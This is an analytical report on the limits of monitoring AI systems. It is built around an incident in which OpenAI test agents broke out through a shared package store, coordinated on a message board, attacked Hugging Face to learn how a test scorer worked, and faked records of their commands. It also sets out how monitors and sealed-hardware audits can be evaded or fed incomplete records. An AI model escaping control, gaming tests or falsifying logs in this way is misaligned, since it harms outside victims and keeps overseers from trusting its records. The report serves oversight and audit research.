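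## What outside monitors cannot see

Even if vendors never closed an account or blocked a tool, an outside monitor would record only what passes between a service and its users. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a model unavailable to customers, during a test that only OpenAI could observe. Hugging Face recorded the attack in detail but could not tell whose agents they were.

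### What stays on the vendor's side

Training shapes how a model behaves, so it is often the best place to look for the cause of a fault. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes odd events during training two months earlier. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI's agents shared. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing data file, used Artifactory to leave a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and wrote their own. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet through Artifactory.

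During this period, OpenAI trained the model behind most of the attack. The model may have learned then that leaving notes and looking for a way out was useful, but outsiders cannot check. A change test can show that a released model behaves differently from last month's version, but not what the company did to it in between.

Companies also use models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI said it never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, but OpenAI had turned off its cyberattack filters to measure its full ability. A monitor with a customer account can test only the released model with its filters on. This gap is serious because an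 internal model can harm people who have never used the company's products.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but users often see only a summary. OpenAI has withheld the full text since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. In August 2026, it let METR publish no more than thirty raw excerpts. In 2025, Google switched Gemini to summaries, and Anthropic began summarising Claude's longer reasoning, which it had previously shown in full. Some vendors return the full text in encrypted form, as Bühler and colleagues noted in 2026. Users of open-weight models can read all of the reasoning, since the model runs on their own hardware.

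A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out the most revealing part. While considering how to falsify the evidence of its actions, one of OpenAI's agents wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" A summary might have said only that the agent was thinking about how the test was scored. The full text doesn't prove why a model acted as it did, since the model may write one thing and act on another, but investigators can at least compare the text with the model's actions.

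When an agent runs its tools on the vendor's servers, the customer depends on the vendor's record of what happened, which the agent may have tampered with. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden process had run a different command. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, though it could not rule out subtler ones. On a customer's own machine, a kernel monitor could have recorded the command that actually ran, as long as the agent had not taken over the kernel.

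Outsiders cannot follow data after the vendor receives it. The recordings of Grok Build's uploads, for example, could not show what xAI did with the repositories afterwards. A user can test for leaks by planting the login details of an otherwise unused account in a test project. If someone logs in, the details have leaked, but the vendor may have kept them, passed them on or trained on them even if nobody does.

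### The view from Hugging Face

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. The company had detected the intrusion itself and had a log of more than 17,000 events. It used this log to identify the malicious dataset that had let the attackers run code on its servers and the credentials they had touched. The number and pattern of the actions also suggested that AI agents had carried them out.

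Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight one. It did not mention that an AI company might have lost control of its own test.

The analysis showed the value of running a model locally. Hugging Face first sent parts of the log to commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because attack commands look the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits them. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching another company.

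Other outsiders had less evidence. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* is based on more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories. Such files can help investigators understand an attacker's methods, but they don't reliably show how many agents took part.

### The view from OpenAI

OpenAI had far more evidence, but was slow to see what it meant. On 27 June a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. They traced the activity to agents taking a cybersecurity test and using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. By 4 July the agents had generated so much traffic that Artifactory failed. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator rights, took the system offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

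On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI apparently did not yet realize that its own agents might be responsible.

After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI looked more closely, and the next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI concluded that its agents had likely carried out the attack and said so publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

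The two companies needed each other's records to identify the attacker. The company with the most data also isn't always the first to notice a problem. Hugging Face saw only what reached its own systems, yet it stopped the attack a week before OpenAI knew about its own role.

### What the transcripts added

METR and Redwood Research had two main sources, both from OpenAI: a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and full reasoning. From these they found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face had seen actions coming from a large number of short-lived machines, but could not have sorted those actions by agent.

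The transcripts also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents had wanted the solutions to the test. HiddenLayer drew a similar conclusion, as did Hugging Face from its own evidence, in a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

The test was a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything.

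The agents already had flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had.

Hugging Face would see much the same thing whether agents were stealing answers or clues about the scoring, but the difference matters for prevention. Better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that could already produce them, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

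| Evidence | What it could establish | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's logs | How the attack worked and which credentials the agents touched | Whose agents they were |
| Both companies' records, compared on 20 July | That OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | How many took part, and why |
| Transcripts and messages given to METR | The number of agents and their written reasons | Causes in training |
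| OpenAI's August report | Earlier events in training and missed warnings | Whether the account is complete |

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings in its report. METR did not see that report before publication and had not agreed to check it. Readers therefore rely largely on OpenAI's account of the events in May and the alert in June. The report includes facts that embarrass the company, which makes it more believable, but outsiders can't tell what it left out.

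### Limits of the transcripts

METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself or question the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI also limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events in May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after the attack. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned fixes.

According to The Decoder, METR would like future investigations to go further and answer questions such as whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR spent six days at OpenAI and says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

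Even within the agreed period, what METR could see depended on how OpenAI selected transcripts. OpenAI found the first set, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could easily have missed agents that helped on the message board without attacking anything themselves. After METR raised the problem, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

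To test how complete the collection was, METR then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that agents in the collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors could copy this test, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test would miss an agent absent from both. METR found signs that some agents had also communicated elsewhere.

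The amount of text was another obstacle, as many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were 2 million, one person reading at 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. METR therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. Sol made mistakes and often accepted an agent's own view of what it was doing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

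METR noticed no deliberate lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught any. Running an open-weight model, like the one Hugging Face used, on OpenAI's premises would have avoided the need for Sol to judge other copies of itself, but that model might have made more mistakes.

### Looking for public traces

An AI system that outsiders cannot inspect may still leave traces elsewhere. *Signals in the Noise*, published in June 2026, draws on earlier research and 14 expert interviews to list 12 kinds of trace that the public might use to detect a system acting outside human control. They include conversations that users post online, secret keys leaked in public code, unusual purchasing records and network traffic to the servers that run advanced models.

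The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 183,000 conversations that people posted between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, such as an AI system deceiving its user or getting round a safeguard. The monthly number was 4.9 times as high at the end as at the start. Some of that increase could come from people using AI agents more or being more willing to post about them. Posted conversations also have the same selection bias as donated ones.

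The experts had the most confidence in monitoring traffic to the companies that run advanced models. An agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of a few providers at every step of its reasoning, however well it hides its other activity. But much ordinary software contacts the same providers, and outsiders rarely have access to enough network traffic to find an unusual pattern.

The study had no confirmed case of lost control on which to test its list. The Hugging Face attack came less than three weeks later and would have been a hard test. OpenAI's agents and the models they used were inside the company, so the traffic between them presumably never crossed the public internet. The agents did leave files in public repositories, but someone would have had to recognise them among millions.

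Fully local agents run on their owner's hardware with an open-weight model, so there is no provider to contact and no bill to pay. *Signals in the Noise* describes the traces visible to outsiders as "close to zero". The remaining traces are mostly indirect, such as faulty code that an agent adds to a public project or a complaint from someone who dealt with the agent.

The owner of such a machine can record everything, including the full reasoning and every system call, but no one else can. A hospital may want this to keep patients' records private, but it also helps someone who wants an agent to commit fraud. *Signals in the Noise* cites an analysis of 8,608 collections of open-weight models that people had modified to weaken their safety training. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals. An owner who chose such a model because it complies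 with unsafe requests would have little reason to install a safety monitor. With a hosted service, the vendor can at least notice the misuse and close the account.

### Whether queries are enough for an audit

Public traces and ordinary accounts leave large gaps, so some questions require access that only the vendor can grant. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need much more than black-box access, which lets them only send prompts and read replies. They want auditors to have white-box access to the model's parameters and internal calculations, as well as information about how the company built and tested the model, such as its training data, code and internal results.

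One reason outside monitors can miss flaws is that searching for them is less efficient without the model's parameters. Suppose an auditor is looking for a string of 20 tokens that makes a model ignore its safety training, and each token could be any of 50,000. There are about a million ways to change just one token in the string. With only black-box access, the auditor has to try changes one at a time. With the parameters, the auditor can use a single calculation, called a gradient, to get a rough estimate of how much each change would help, then try the most promising few hundred.

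White-box access also lets an auditor train the model a little further, which can reveal dangerous knowledge that its refusals normally hide. The same access can help the auditor explain a fault, since the cause is hard to infer from a harmful reply alone.

An auditor querying a model needs only one harmful reply to prove that a fault exists, and CCDH collected hundreds with only ordinary access. Proving that a fault is rare takes many more replies. If 1,000 independent replies are all harmless, the true rate of harmful ones could still be about 0.3%. For a service with 10 million similar conversations a day, that would be 30,000 harmful replies daily. This estimate also assumes the auditor's prompts resemble those real users send.

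A later experiment, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), supports the case for deeper access. Four teams tried to find a secret goal that a model had been trained to pursue. The three teams with the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is weak evidence because only one team had such limited access, and the experiment doesn't show how much the parameters and the data each helped.

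Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their tests remotely without being able to copy the model's parameters, or work in secure rooms under contract.

METR's investigation suggests that access to internal records can matter more than the ability to prompt a model or inspect its parameters. METR could not query the main research model, but it learned a great deal from what the agents had already written. More queries to GPT-5.6 Sol would not have revealed how 700 agents had organised an attack.

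### A monitor inside sealed hardware

To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the reasoning that METR could publish. One possible way around such conflicts is to let a program that both sides have agreed on read the private data and release only an agreed answer. The vendor still has to consent, but the other side has to take less on trust.

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* addresses a dispute between AI companies, which may want to search customers' conversations for signs of misuse, and customers, who fear the companies will search for other things too. It proposes that both sides sign a plan specifying what a company may look for. The customers can then check that the monitoring stays within the plan, and the company gets the safety information it needs without reading everything.

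A related proposal, known as an auditor in a box, uses the same method to check the AI company itself. Suppose an auditor wants to know each week whether any agent inside the company has tried to falsify its own records. The process would go like this:

1. The auditor and the company write a plan that names the data, an open-weight model, the model's exact instructions and the permitted answer. Both sign it.
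2. The program that will carry out the plan starts in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read.
3. The hardware calculates a hash of the program and signs it. This signed statement is the attestation. Each side compares the hash with that of the published program.
4. The company encrypts its records so that only the program in the sealed area can read them, and sends them in.
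5. The program checks that the question falls within the signed plan. If it does, the model reads the records, and if it doesn't, the program refuses.
6. Only the permitted answer comes out, in this case "yes" or "no".

If either side wants to change the question or the model's instructions, both have to sign again. The company also has little reason to worry about leaking secrets. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, so a year of weekly answers could reveal at most 52, about as much as six letters of ordinary text.

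Attestation proves that genuine hardware loaded a particular program. The proof depends on the chip's maker, and some attacks can extract information from sealed areas. Attestation doesn't prove that the program's answer is correct, because the model might misread a record or the records might contain text written to mislead it. The model is open-weight, so a dishonest company could practise on its own copy until it found text that worked.

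Attestation also cannot reveal records that the company never fed in. About 700 agents joined the attack. If OpenAI had put only its first 285 transcripts into such a box, and the plan had called for a count of the agents involved, the answer would have been at most 285 and the attestation would still have been valid.

The auditor-in-a-box proposal tries to deal with this through regular visits. An auditor first examines the company's systems from the inside, decides what to ask and connects the box to the right records. On later visits, the auditor checks that the connection is still in place and that nothing important bypasses it. The box can keep checking between visits, but it does not replace an auditor with internal access.

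Customers could keep hashes of what they sent and received, as a browser monitor can, and the program could then check whether those conversations were among the records the company had given it. If the company left out a random 10% of conversations, a check of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one missing. The company and its customers would have to store conversations in exactly the same form. The check would not work for internal agents, which have no customers to keep a second copy.

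The auditor in a box has an open-source prototype that runs on real hardware of this kind. In its example, a user supplies a batch of her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them are about work. The program returns only the totals. The prototype is far from ready for sensitive data, because anyone who opens the demonstration can sign in as both parties and see what each has submitted, and no determined opponent has yet tested its security.

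A sealed program also covers only the questions someone thought to put in the plan. METR's researchers kept seeing the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages and at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned it was a name, usually of an agent that had organised much of the others' work. If they had written a plan after the first visit, they might have included a question about a project stage rather than an agent.
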